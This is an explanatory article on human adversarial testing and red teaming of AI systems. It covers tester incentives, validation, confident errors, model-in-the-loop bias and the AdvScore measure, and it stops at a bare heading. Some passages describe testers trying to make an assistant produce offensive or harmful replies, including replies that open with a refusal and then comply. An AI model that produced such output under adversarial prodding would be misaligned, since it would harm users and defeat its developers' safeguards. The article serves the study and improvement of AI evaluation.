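# Human adversarial questioning of AI systems: what testers find, how to reward them and how to keep them

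## What is human adversarial questioning, and how does a session run?

In human adversarial questioning, people called testers invent new questions or tasks to try to make an AI system fail. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) lists contracted experts, employees, volunteers, crowd workers and ordinary users among those who do such work. Questions that would fool anybody are not useful. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues built a web platform for this kind of testing, described in *Dynabench* (2021), and asked testers for examples that a model would get wrong but another person would not.

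Human adversarial questioning is a form of red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as its adversary. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) instead traces the colour to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought red teaming to computer security in the 1980s, with teams that played the attacker against classified systems. According to Majumdar and colleagues, hardly anyone in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to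 that time. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found no agreement on what the activity includes or what counts as success. Human adversarial questioning also grew out of language research, where from the late 2010s several groups had people try to break their models because the existing tests had become too easy.

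Those existing tests were mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, the same for every system. A benchmark makes systems easy to compare, but it becomes less useful once they score near the maximum. Kiela and colleagues recount that models saturated GLUE, a suite of language tests from 2018, within a year, though its creators had thought it beyond the methods of the day. A good score can also mislead, because models learn to exploit statistical quirks in a question set. A tester who writes new questions can focus on whatever the system seems weak at. But systems tested this way are harder to compare, because they have usually faced different questions.

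In a random check, someone marks a sample of the system's ordinary output, which gives a fair estimate of how often the system errs in normal use. Adversarial questioning cannot give that estimate. But when the system is good, nearly all the effort of a random check goes into marking correct answers, and rare mistakes are slow to turn up. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, single out the cases where a model is confident and wrong. Developers can look for other errors among low-confidence answers, but confident errors come with no such warning, so people have to search for them, as a 2015 project called Beat the Machine challenged people to do.

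Automated attack programs also search for failures, and they work far faster than people. However, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) note in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, that machine-made attacks often look arbitrary and unintelligible to a human reader. When one language model attacks another, a further program usually has to identify the successful attacks. Feffer and colleagues point out that these programs are trained on older collections of offensive replies, which cover only certain kinds of offence. Human testers are slower and cost more, but their questions are ones that a person might ask.

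### A session, step by step

Suppose a research group wants to test a small language model on everyday reasoning and hires testers through a crowdwork website, where people do short online tasks for pay.

The session opens with instructions on what the system does, what counts as a failure and how many tries the tester gets. Some organisers let testers practise before they start. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), written after a contest in this kind of work, recommends dry runs because they may help testers form early hunches about a model's weak points.

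Then the tester writes a question: "Marta's watch is ten minutes fast. It shows 9:45 when she reaches the platform. Her train leaves on time at 9:40. Has she missed it?" The tester also records the right answer, which is no, because the real time is 9:35.

The system immediately answers that yes, she has missed it. Researchers call this arrangement a model in the loop. The immediate answer lets the tester adapt, so if the system had got Marta's question right, she might have added a second clock on her next attempt. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the best-documented projects of this kind. Testers read a short passage and wrote a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the passage, hoping that the model would misjudge it. After each try they saw the probability the model had assigned to each verdict, so they could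 tell how close they had come to fooling it. They had five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), a project about photographs, the task ended at the first success or after ten questions, and testers could skip a picture after three failures.

The next step is to claim that the system failed. This claim is automatic when the right answer is already on record, as it is here, because the tester had put down no and the system said yes. Nie and colleagues also asked testers for a reason. In this example, the reason might be that the system compared the watch with the timetable without allowing for the watch being fast.

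At this point only the tester believes that the system was wrong. Validation is a check, usually by other people, that the tester is right and the question was fair. If the tester had written that Marta's watch was "ten minutes off", the validators should reject the question, because "off" could mean slow, and with a slow watch the answer would be yes. Nie and colleagues showed each apparent failure to two verifiers and brought in a third if they disagreed. In the first round the model contradicted the tester on 29.68% of examples, but verifiers confirmed an error on only 18.33%. In the second round the figures were 16.59% and 8.07%, so verifiers confirmed only about half of the apparent failures. A success rate, meaning the share of a tester's attempts that produce a failure, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts claimed or validated failures.

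Questions written by experts need experts to check them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected academic questions from nearly 1,000 specialists and tried each one on several leading models before accepting it. More than 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models. These went on to reviewers with graduate degrees, and the public exam has 2,500. Mistakes can still get through this review. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later audit of the exam, treats a question that several strong models all miss as a possible sign of unclear wording or a faulty answer key.

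Once the validators have confirmed the Marta question, the tester gets a bonus of, say, 50 cents. Nie and colleagues paid a standard rate, plus a bonus only for verified failures. Other organisers offer a bounty, a payment promised for any failure that meets stated criteria, often only to the first person who finds it. Others set up a prize pool, a fixed sum that contestants divide by rank or number of successes. *Humanity's Last Exam* had a pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question.

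The group can now add the Marta question to a test set for measuring other systems, or add the question and its right answer to the training data for the next version of the model. It should not do both with the same question, since a correct answer is not evidence of ability if the model was trained on it. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds, training a stronger model after each round and having testers question it again. They also kept some testers' work out of the training data, so that a model could not score well on the test just by learning those testers' habits.

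### Wrong answers and forbidden behaviour

The Marta question is meant to elicit a wrong answer. In many sessions, testers instead try to elicit forbidden behaviour, which is anything the system can do but its developer doesn't want it to do, such as insulting people or helping with a crime. Ganguli and colleagues ran sessions of this kind with 324 US crowd workers. They asked the workers to get an AI assistant to say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things, gave them a few sample topics and left the rest to their imagination. At each turn, the tester saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the tester rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Testers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, regardless of the results.

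Failures of this kind are harder to judge. If the tester asks the system to mock Marta for being late and it answers with a mild joke about her watch, one validator may see an insult and another nothing wrong, and they can't settle it by checking a timetable. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it too subjective, then had three reviewers re-rate a sample of 1,000 conversations. Agreement was low. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.32, or 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no. The raters may also have lacked the knowledge of chemistry or weapons that some conversations called for.

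Those numbers alone shouldn't carry much weight, because people disagree about wrong answers as well. *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), whose validators checked plain reading-comprehension questions, reports a kappa of 0.46, which is hardly better. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, so the studies are not strictly comparable. But people can settle a dispute about Marta's train by working out the time, while settling the one about the joke requires somebody to decide first what the rule is.

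Red-teaming studies often don't define the harm they are looking for. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. The researchers then ran eight automated judging methods on the same replies. On one model's 520 replies, one method counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%, while a researcher labelling by hand counted 5.0%. Those two methods also disagreed about which of two models was safer. Some of the gap was due to error, since one program flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. But the methods also used different criteria. Some in effect checked whether the system had done as it was told, and others whether the result could hurt anyone. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies compared, but success rates were so low that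 disagreement over the rest was enough to change the result.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, who described such cases. A reply may open with a refusal and then comply, be acceptable in one part but not another, or comply by giving instructions too fanciful for anyone to use. Harmless replies can also be hard to classify. When 17 people rated replies for *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), they disagreed most often over whether the model had refused outright or given a harmless answer.

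### What an attempt is worth to the tester

Whatever testers are looking for, they face the same sum. The expected reward from one attempt is the success rate times the bonus, and the tester sets that against the time and effort the attempt takes. Over an hour:

expected bonus per hour = attempts per hour × success rate × bonus

A tester who makes 30 attempts an hour and gets a 50-cent bonus for each success earns 30 × 0.25 × $0.50 = $3.75 an hour if a quarter of the attempts succeed. If only one in a hundred succeeds, the tester earns 15 cents an hour, and the organiser would have to raise the bonus to $12.50 to restore the $3.75. At that rate, a success takes three hours and twenty minutes on average, and about three in four hours pass without one.

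Even at the better of these rates, the pay is poor. Someone who could earn $15 an hour elsewhere gives up 50 cents with each two-minute attempt, so a 50-cent bonus would barely make up for that if every attempt succeeded. This is a good reason to pay a base rate as well, or to offer something other than money.

A 1% success rate is not far-fetched. Bartolo and colleagues paid testers a bonus for each validated failure of a strong reading-comprehension model. The median attempt took about a minute, 1.86% of attempts produced a validated failure, and the researchers put the time per validated failure at 4,863 seconds, or 81 minutes. A 50-cent bonus at that pace would add 37 cents an hour. (Workers who wrote ordinary questions, with no model to beat, needed more than three hours per failure, so trying to fool the model did help.)

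Failures generally get harder to find as the system improves. In the project by Nie and colleagues, the verified error rate fell from 18.33% in the first round to between 8% and 9% in the next two. The average time per verified failure rose from 199 seconds to 355 in the second round, then fell to 284 in the third, when the passages came from more varied sources. The researchers raised pay as the rounds got harder. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and validating an example in that project at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two earlier collections without an adversary, and expected such costs to keep rising as models improved. The Marta question might earn a tester the 50 cents against a weak model, but a leading model of 2026 would almost certainly answer it correctly. The tester would then have to think of a cleverer question, which would take longer and probably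 fail too.

So testing becomes less rewarding as the system improves, just when the remaining failures are hardest to find by other means. If testers stop reporting failures, the system may have become reliable or the testers may have stopped trying, and an organiser cannot tell which from the number of failures alone. The organiser also needs to know how many attempts people made and the retention, meaning the share of testers who came back after their first session or event. All the sessions described so far have a one-way design, in which only the human asks and only the system can fail, so a tester facing a very good system has little to look forward to except another correct answer. In a two-way design, the system also questions, challenges or judges the human.

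## What do paid failure-hunters find that random checks miss?

Companies don't want their brands to appear on racist or pornographic web pages, so online advertising firms screen pages with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. *Beat the Machine*, a short 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, reported what happened when the researchers paid people to find pages that two such classifiers got wrong. The paper set out much of the case for human adversarial questioning, and its early designs had incentive problems that any organiser might face. A longer journal version followed in 2015.

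The idea came from an earlier failure. In the talk *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Amazon's crowdwork website), Ipeirotis (2011) describes how workers searched the web for example pages to train a classifier. Eventually they kept submitting pages much like those already collected, because they weren't rewarded for finding new kinds. The classifier did very well in tests on pages from the same collection but failed in use, because the web contained kinds of pages that the collection did not.

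Attenberg and colleagues called such failures, in which a system is confident and wrong, unknown unknowns, a phrase they took from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. Han, Dong and Demartini's *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (2021) describes a model that had learned to recognise only zebras, birds and trains. Given a picture of an aeroplane, it answered "bird" with a confidence of 0.999. If its confidence had been 0.4, the error would have been a known unknown, and a developer checking the least certain answers could have caught it.

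Ordinary use may never reveal an unknown unknown. A bank eventually learns of a fraud it missed because the customer complains, but usually nobody tells a firm that its classifier passed a hateful page as harmless.

### One miss in 20,000 pages

Attenberg and colleagues work through an example. Suppose that one web page in a thousand contains hate speech, which is more than the true share, and that a classifier is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. (The paper has "95% error rate", but the sums only work with 95% accuracy.) The classifier misses 5% of the hateful pages, so the share of all pages that are both hateful and missed is

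0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

Someone checking pages at random will have to read about 20,000 to find one miss. The classifier will have flagged about 1,000 harmless pages among those by mistake, so skipping every flagged page still leaves about 19,000 to read.

In his talk, Ipeirotis gave prices for a similar job, sorting websites by how much adult content they contained. An undergraduate intern sorted 200 sites an hour for $15, and Mechanical Turk workers sorted 2,500 an hour for $12. At those rates, 20,000 pages would cost $1,500 with the intern or $96 with the Mechanical Turk workers. Even $1,500 may be affordable, but human labelers make mistakes too. If they wrongly mark just 1% of the harmless pages as hateful, nearly 200 harmless pages will look like misses for every real miss, and someone will have to check them all again.

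Even a miss rate that a firm might accept, such as one page in 20,000, would let 50,000 hateful pages through a system that screens a billion, and a single ad on one of them can embarrass the advertiser. Unusual kinds of hate speech are rarer still, and a classifier may miss them completely because its builders never thought of them. Attenberg and colleagues mention real cases of hatred of dwarves and of data miners.

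### Four versions of the task

At first the researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to submit URLs of pages they expected the classifier to get wrong. Workers earned 1 cent for every five URLs, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had got wrong. Separately recruited judges decided what each page contained, which took from a few minutes to a few hours. Until then, the workers didn't know whether they were doing well.

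So the researchers let testers see the classifier's verdict on a page immediately. A tester who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which were converted to money if the judges confirmed the error. Testers went for the easiest errors, which were harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, but the researchers mainly wanted hateful pages that it had passed as harmless. In the example above, wrongly flagged pages outnumber missed ones by about 1,000 to 1, so submitting them was a sensible way to earn the bonus. Other testers cheated by submitting random addresses and claiming every time that the classifier was wrong.

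The researchers then split the work into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the classifier passed and one for harmless pages that it flagged. This simplified the instructions and let the researchers reject useless submissions quickly. In the search for missed hate speech, for instance, they could reject any page that the classifier had clearly flagged as hateful, without asking a judge.

The bonus was still flat, so it paid as much for an error on a borderline page as for a confident error. The firm could have found the borderline errors itself by checking pages with uncertain scores, so in the final version the bonus grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. An error at close to 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and an error at 75% earned proportionally less. Testers also got a small bonus when the classifier was right but unsure, for example when it gave a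 hateful page only a 60% chance of being hateful.

Attenberg and colleagues give no figures for the earlier versions and did not run a flat bonus alongside the final version. Paying by confidence is a reasonable answer to the problem they describe, but their study can't show how much it changed what testers looked for.

### More errors, and more serious ones

The researchers compared the final version with the usual quality check, a stratified random sample. The checker divides the range of scores into bands of equal width and takes the same number of pages from each. With ten bands and 1,000 pages to check, that means 100 pages per band, even if 95% of the web falls in the band nearest to "harmless". Pages with uncertain scores and errors are therefore both much more common in the sample than in normal use.

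For adult content, checkers found errors in 16% of the sampled pages, while more than 25% of the testers' submissions were errors. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%.

The errors also differed in kind. A quarter of the errors that testers found, or about one submission in fifteen, were offensive pages that the classifier had rated harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors in the stratified sample were near misses on pages that it had classified with low confidence.

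Attenberg and colleagues also checked whether the testers had found patterns or just oddities. They trained a new classifier only on the testers' finds, to tell wrongly passed pages from wrongly flagged ones. It did well on finds held back from its training, which would have been unlikely if the pages were unrelated. A classifier trained on the errors from the sample did less well, and neither classifier was much use on the other's set of errors. The researchers concluded that the testers had reached whole areas that the original classifier got wrong and that sampling had left unexplored.

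The testers' habits may explain part of this pattern. Ipeirotis said in the talk that once people find a hole they keep probing it, and gave pornography in several languages as an example. If a few testers each sent in dozens of similar pages, their finds would look coherent even if most of the classifier's confident errors were scattered, and the same weakness would be counted many times in the 27%. Under the rewards he presented, testers earned the most for confident errors of a kind the researchers did not already know about.

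### How fair was the comparison?

The higher success rate is a weaker argument for paying testers than the quarter of their finds that the classifier's scores gave no warning of. Attenberg and colleagues point out that their sample would have contained more errors if they had drawn more pages from the uncertain bands. If a classifier's scores are accurate, half of its verdicts at 50% confidence are wrong. A checker who looked only at those would easily beat 27%, but only by finding errors that the scores had already flagged.

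The 27% also doesn't measure the error rate in normal use, because testers picked pages they expected the classifier to get wrong and saw its verdict before deciding whether to submit them. Suppose a tester tries 100 pages, drops 80, and submits 20, of which 5 are real errors. The success rate is 25% per submission but 5% per page tried. Attenberg and colleagues don't report how many pages testers dropped or how long they searched, so we can't tell whether an hour of hunting finds more errors than an hour of random checking.

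In his talk, Ipeirotis put the error rate among submissions at 10 to 100 times the base rate. If about a quarter of submissions were errors, the base rate would have been between 0.25% and 2.5%. To find out how much a weakness matters, a developer has to estimate how many pages it affects. Ipeirotis planned to do this by searching the web for pages like the ones testers had found, and to pay more for errors that turned out to be common.

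Confidence scores need some care as well. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, point out that some errors are to be expected at any confidence below 100%. Out of 100 predictions made at 90% confidence, about 10 should be wrong, and a search that finds 10 errors among them has done no better than picking at random. They therefore divide the number of errors found by the number that the stated confidence would lead one to expect:

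standardized discovery ratio = errors found ÷ errors expected

Finding 30 errors among those 100 predictions would give a ratio of 3. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) adapted the measure from medical statistics, where researchers compare the number of deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk. The most serious errors found in *Beat the Machine* easily exceed the expected number, which is zero at 100% confidence.

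Ipeirotis reported that the researchers had not managed to incorporate the errors they found into the existing classifier without making it worse overall. However, they did know which kinds of page to distrust.

Later researchers usually cite the 2015 journal version, often for the claim that confident errors are systematic. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, cite it for the finding that many such errors cluster in what they call blind spots. In an interview about the journal version with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis argued that a machine works only with the data it has, while people can think of cases missing from the data. By then Ipeirotis was using the approach on financial misconduct, with independent analysts inventing cases that nobody had caught yet.

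### Have later searches borne this out?

Later work gives more support to the claim that confident errors cluster than to the claim that paying people is the best way to find them. In *FALCON-Discover*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) used software and no human testers to search seven tabular datasets for errors made with at least 90% confidence. In some datasets, a small fraction of the predictions contained a disproportionate share of these errors. In others, the pattern was weaker or there were too few confident errors to tell. Ranking the predictions by confidence alone recovered few of the errors, so a developer can't find them just by checking the most confident predictions first.

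Software can also direct people to confident errors. Bennette and colleagues wrote a program that chose images for a person to check based on how small a change would alter the classifier's answer. It found confident errors at a higher rate than the classifier's scores implied.

In *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019), a program worked out simple rules that approximated a classifier's confident predictions, for example that a film review is positive if it contains "best" and does not contain "bad". Paid workers on Mechanical Turk saw a rule and a text that fitted it. If the text really was positive, they had to rewrite it so that it became negative but still fitted the rule, as in "The best thing about this film is that it ends". The method was scored by the errors found minus the cost of the work, and on three collections of text it beat a purely algorithmic search by 67.5%,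 32.1% and 68.5%. On two of the three, testers also did much better with the rules than without them. However, the researchers had deliberately removed part of the training data so that there would be enough confident errors to find. The gains may be smaller on a system whose developers have trained it as well as they can.

Testers find it harder to supply photographs than text, which they can write themselves. Han and colleagues argue that producing images that fool a classifier, or searching the web for them, is too difficult on a large scale. CATS4ML, the public challenge that Aroyo and Paritosh announced at Google, avoided some of this difficulty by sending participants to an existing collection, Open Images. Participants looked for photographs that models would get wrong on any of 24 labels. An entry scored if human raters disagreed with several models' average score for the label. The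 organisers wanted unaltered photographs because images doctored to fool a machine reveal less about its everyday failures.

*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) reports 13,000 submissions, from which the organisers compiled a set of typical failures and a new test set. But submissions are not validated failures, and their number can't show how many of the same photographs a stratified sample would have found with the same effort.

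## Do the failures found show what a system is really bad at?

Once validators confirm a failure, the tester has shown that the system can fail in that way. Sometimes that is all a developer needs to know. If a bank's assistant tells one customer to send their savings to a fraudster, the bank doesn't need an error rate before it acts. Kiela and colleagues similarly defend adversarial testing by arguing that the worst case matters more than the average one in critical uses.

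But people usually want to conclude more than that, such as that the system is bad at arithmetic, or worse than a competitor's. Suppose testers write 100 questions about clocks and timetables, and 30 of them fool the model. The model may be bad at telling the time, but it's also possible that the first tester to succeed asked about a clock and the others copied the idea, that another model would have answered most of the 30 correctly, or that some of the questions would confuse anybody.

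Success rates from different projects are hard to compare for the same reasons. Kiela and colleagues launched their platform, Dynabench, with four tasks. Validated errors made up about 33% of the examples in language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another), 34% in answering questions about a passage, 35% in judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 44% in spotting hate speech. The researchers warned against comparing these rates because the tasks used different interfaces and models. Even the rate for a single task depends on how it is calculated. Nearly all of the 170,294 language-inference examples seem to come from Adversarial NLI, for which Nie and colleagues report a verified error rate of 9.52%. Presumably the two teams divided by different totals.

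### When is the model wrong?

In a 2022 contest on Dynabench, entrants wrote 100 questions about short passages, and a model answered each one by copying out a stretch of the passage. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* is an account by three entrants, all with postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. The platform's software decided on the spot whether a question had fooled the model. The three testers then went through the verdicts themselves, with these results:

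| | Testers: model was wrong | Testers: model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Software: fooled | 45 | 2 |
| Software: not fooled | 10 | 43 |

The software counted 47 failures and the testers counted 55. Outside validators had not yet checked any of these failures, and the testers stood to benefit from a high number.

The two false positives were testers' mistakes in marking the right answer. Most of the ten missed failures came from the scoring rule, which accepted the model's answer if its word overlap with the tester's answer scored above 40%. One question asked what a film producer was working on. The right answer was "a sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", which is a different film. All four words of the model's answer appear in the right answer, so it scored well over 70% and passed.

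The testers also found that the model tended to give short answers, and they exploited this. When they asked for the "full location" of a television plot, the model answered "South Pacific Ocean", but they wanted a mysterious island somewhere in that ocean. Many people would accept the model's answer. The testers blamed its training, which had used the same overlap score and so rewarded brief answers. If they were right, this failure reflects the scoring rule more than the model's ability to read.

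The testers' results also depended on what they knew. They fooled the model with all four of their science questions and five of seven on literature, but with only eight of 23 on sport. They were more familiar with science, and they found passages full of data and lists, as in sport, harder to work with, so these results don't show that the model was bad at science and good at sport. The testers also improved with practice. In sessions where one tester worked alone, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from zero to 44%, then 50%, then 61%, although the model never changed. The samples were small, but an organiser who saw only the success rates might have thought that the model was getting worse.

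### The bias against the model in the loop

A test set built from one model's mistakes will make that model look bad. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, an extreme case, testers wrote examples to fool BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The test set contained only BERT's confirmed errors, so BERT scored 0%. RoBERTa, a stronger model from Facebook, scored 47.6% after training on the same ordinary data. Guessing would have scored about 33%, since the three possible answers were equally common.

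RoBERTa was the model in the loop for the next two rounds, and the order reversed. After both models had trained on the first round's examples, RoBERTa scored 19.3% on the second-round test and BERT scored 32.6%. On the third-round test, they scored 20.4% and 33.4%. Anyone choosing between them on these scores would have picked BERT, although RoBERTa was clearly better on a standard test of the same skill, scoring about 91% to BERT's 86%. BERT did no better than guessing on the new questions, and RoBERTa did worse than guessing because the testers had kept going until they found questions it got wrong.

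Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) looked for this bias on a larger scale in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 models in turn to filter four existing test sets, removing the questions each model answered easily. The remaining questions were harder for nearly every model. On one set, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, and all but the weakest dropped several places on tests they had been used to filter. Filtering with stronger models also left more of the questions that human labellers had disagreed about.

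That was a test of automatic filtering. Phang and colleagues had only two collections of questions written by people, covering two models they could compare, and they called this evidence too limited for strong conclusions. They advised researchers to evaluate a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

The usual reply is to put several models in the loop. Nie and colleagues tried a mild version in their later rounds, sending each attempt to one of several RoBERTa models trained from different random starting points. This kept testers from exploiting the quirks of a single copy, but RoBERTa still scored below chance. Kiela and colleagues therefore began a fourth round with two models of different designs. They accepted that nobody can put future models in the loop, but hoped a mixture of good current ones would be close enough.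 A mixture makes the test fairer, but if a question has to fool every model, testers will succeed less often and earn fewer bonuses.

### Do models learn anything general from their failures?

Training a model on the failures can also show what they mean. If testers have exposed a real gap in its reading ability, the model should get better at answering other people's questions too, whereas if they have only found odd questions, it should improve only on questions like those.

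Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this with 984 crowd workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to try to fool BERT, try to fool another model called ELECTRA, or write ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same passages and earned $0.75 for five questions. Those facing a model got another $0.15 for each question that fooled it. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

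The researchers then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each group. Training on adversarial questions usually helped on adversarial tests. On one such test, RoBERTa got 21.9% of answers exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary questions.

On 12 outside collections of questions, adversarial training usually hurt performance. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions. On a biomedical collection, for example, it got 35.1% exactly right after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it. Adversarial training often helped on DROP, a clear exception, whose questions had also been collected adversarially.

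Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on a random draw from all the questions the adversarial writers had produced, whether or not they had fooled the model. BERT trained this way scored 30.3% on the biomedical collection, and on most tests the random draw gave better results than only the questions that had fooled the model, probably because those questions are an unrepresentative sample. In sets of equal size, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good with dates, so questions about dates rarely earned the bonus and testers had little reason to write them. A model trained only on questions that fooled it gets few examples of the ordinary questions it will mostly face. Mixing the questions that fooled the model with the original training data reduced the damage, though ordinary questions still gave better results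 on many of the tests.

One round may also be too few. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20. To make this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs from old books. Crowd workers wrote statements that either followed from a paragraph or didn't. One group wrote with no model, one against a fixed model, and one against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, or 11,000 in all, and validators confirmed between 6,900 and 7,700 of each group's statements.

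For the final test, researchers wrote about 1,000 statements on the same paragraphs without trying them against a model. Of the three groups' training statements, those written with no model worked best for the first four rounds. Their benefit then levelled off, and by the twentieth round the statements written against the updated model worked better. A model trained on these made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the statements written with no model. Training on the statements written against the fixed model gave a result in between.

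Updating the model seems to have pushed testers to keep finding new kinds of statement. Their sentences grew more complex from round to round, while the other two groups' sentences stayed about the same. They also fooled the updated model less and less often. Their examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones.

The testers had written against RoBERTa, but their statements also helped a different model, ALBERT, so the failures were not just RoBERTa's. ALBERT scored 85.8% after training on these statements and 83.1% after training on the statements written with no model. On two outside test sets, however, all three kinds of training gave similar results. The twenty rounds had shown fairly well what models got wrong about these ten paragraphs, but the benefit of training on them did not extend to other texts.

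Dynabench's hate-speech project had a more encouraging result. Trained analysts wrote adversarial examples over four rounds, and for about half of the entries in the later rounds they also made a small edit that changed the correct label. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a test designed by other researchers. But the project had no comparison group writing ordinary examples, so the improvement may have come from the extra data, the analysts' training or the paired edits.

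### Can people answer the questions?

A tester who earns a bonus for every failure has a reason to write misleading questions, as long as they get past the validators. Kaushik and colleagues told workers not to ask about the structure of a passage, but some did anyway. One asked for the number one digit less than the largest number in the text. A few such questions survived validation. The three entrants in the 2022 contest admitted that many of their successful questions were unnatural. One of their questions began "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass" and continued for another 17 words.

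Whether a failure shows a real weakness depends partly on the question writer's skill. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024) describes a contest in which volunteers wrote trivia questions to defeat language models. The researchers judged 57% of the questions from trivia experts acceptable, but only 38% of those from college students. They rejected vague questions, such as which hit song of 1987 has a line that rhymes with "ketchup". The writer wanted "Never Gonna Give You Up" and ChatGPT named a different song, but many songs might fit. The researchers estimated that 39% of the questions were hard only for machines and 36% were hard for both machines and people.

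Organisers can discourage bad questions by penalising them, as in the game CommonsenseQA 2.0, or by giving testers real text to start from. In Dynabench's project on positive and negative texts, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied sentences than those who started from nothing.

A more direct remedy is an answerability check, in which people try the question without seeing the intended answer. Wallace and colleagues collected 15 answers to each statement in their final test and dropped the 21 statements that nine or fewer people got right. This works when most people should know the answer. Nearly everyone may fail a hard trivia question even though it is fair, so it also matters who got it right. The question is probably hard if the strongest players answer correctly and the weaker ones don't, but probably vague if success is unrelated to skill.

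Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turned this idea into a measure called AdvScore. It starts from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each person or model has a skill β, and each question has a difficulty θ and a discriminability γ. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ))).

If skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The larger γ is, the more sharply the chance rises with skill. For an ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state, γ is close to zero and everyone's chance is close to 50%. The researchers estimate all three quantities from a table of who answered what correctly. They then calculate, for each question,

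AdvScore = μ ÷ (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

Here μ is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means typical of the better half or so of each group. The penalty δ measures how much the top human experts differ in their chances of answering correctly, since a wide spread may mean the question is poorly worded. The bonus κ is larger for questions that better separate strong answerers from weak ones. It equals 1 − e^(−γ), so it lies between 0 and 1.

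Suppose skilled people have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and skilled models 50%, with δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.9. The score is 0.3 ÷ 1.1 × 1.9, or about 0.52. The score is zero if people and models do equally well, and negative if models do better. The penalty for disagreement is mild, because δ can't exceed 0.5 and so can cut the score by a third at most. Most of the protection against vague questions comes from μ, which shrinks towards zero when skill makes no difference.

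A dataset's score is the average over its questions. AdvQA, which Sung and colleagues built from the trivia contest, scored 0.31. TrickMe, an older trivia set, scored 0.13. FM2, a set of claims to fact-check, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of general-knowledge questions, scored −0.21. They also recalculated the scores using each year's models from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 and then fell sharply, while FM2 and Bamboogle had been negative since 2022. By then, some questions that once exposed a weakness in models were harder for people than for models.

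The comparison somewhat favours AdvQA, because an editor and the contestants had already removed its poor questions, cutting 399 to 182, and teams of trivia experts supplied many of the human answers. Bamboogle's human answers came from crowd workers. In the researchers' sample answers, one person did not know who directed the highest-grossing film, but GPT-4 did. A negative score can therefore mean that the models are strong or that the people were not very knowledgeable. AdvScore is a good way to check whether a test set is out of date, but it is expensive because it needs many human answers, preferably from experts.

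### Humanity's Last Exam

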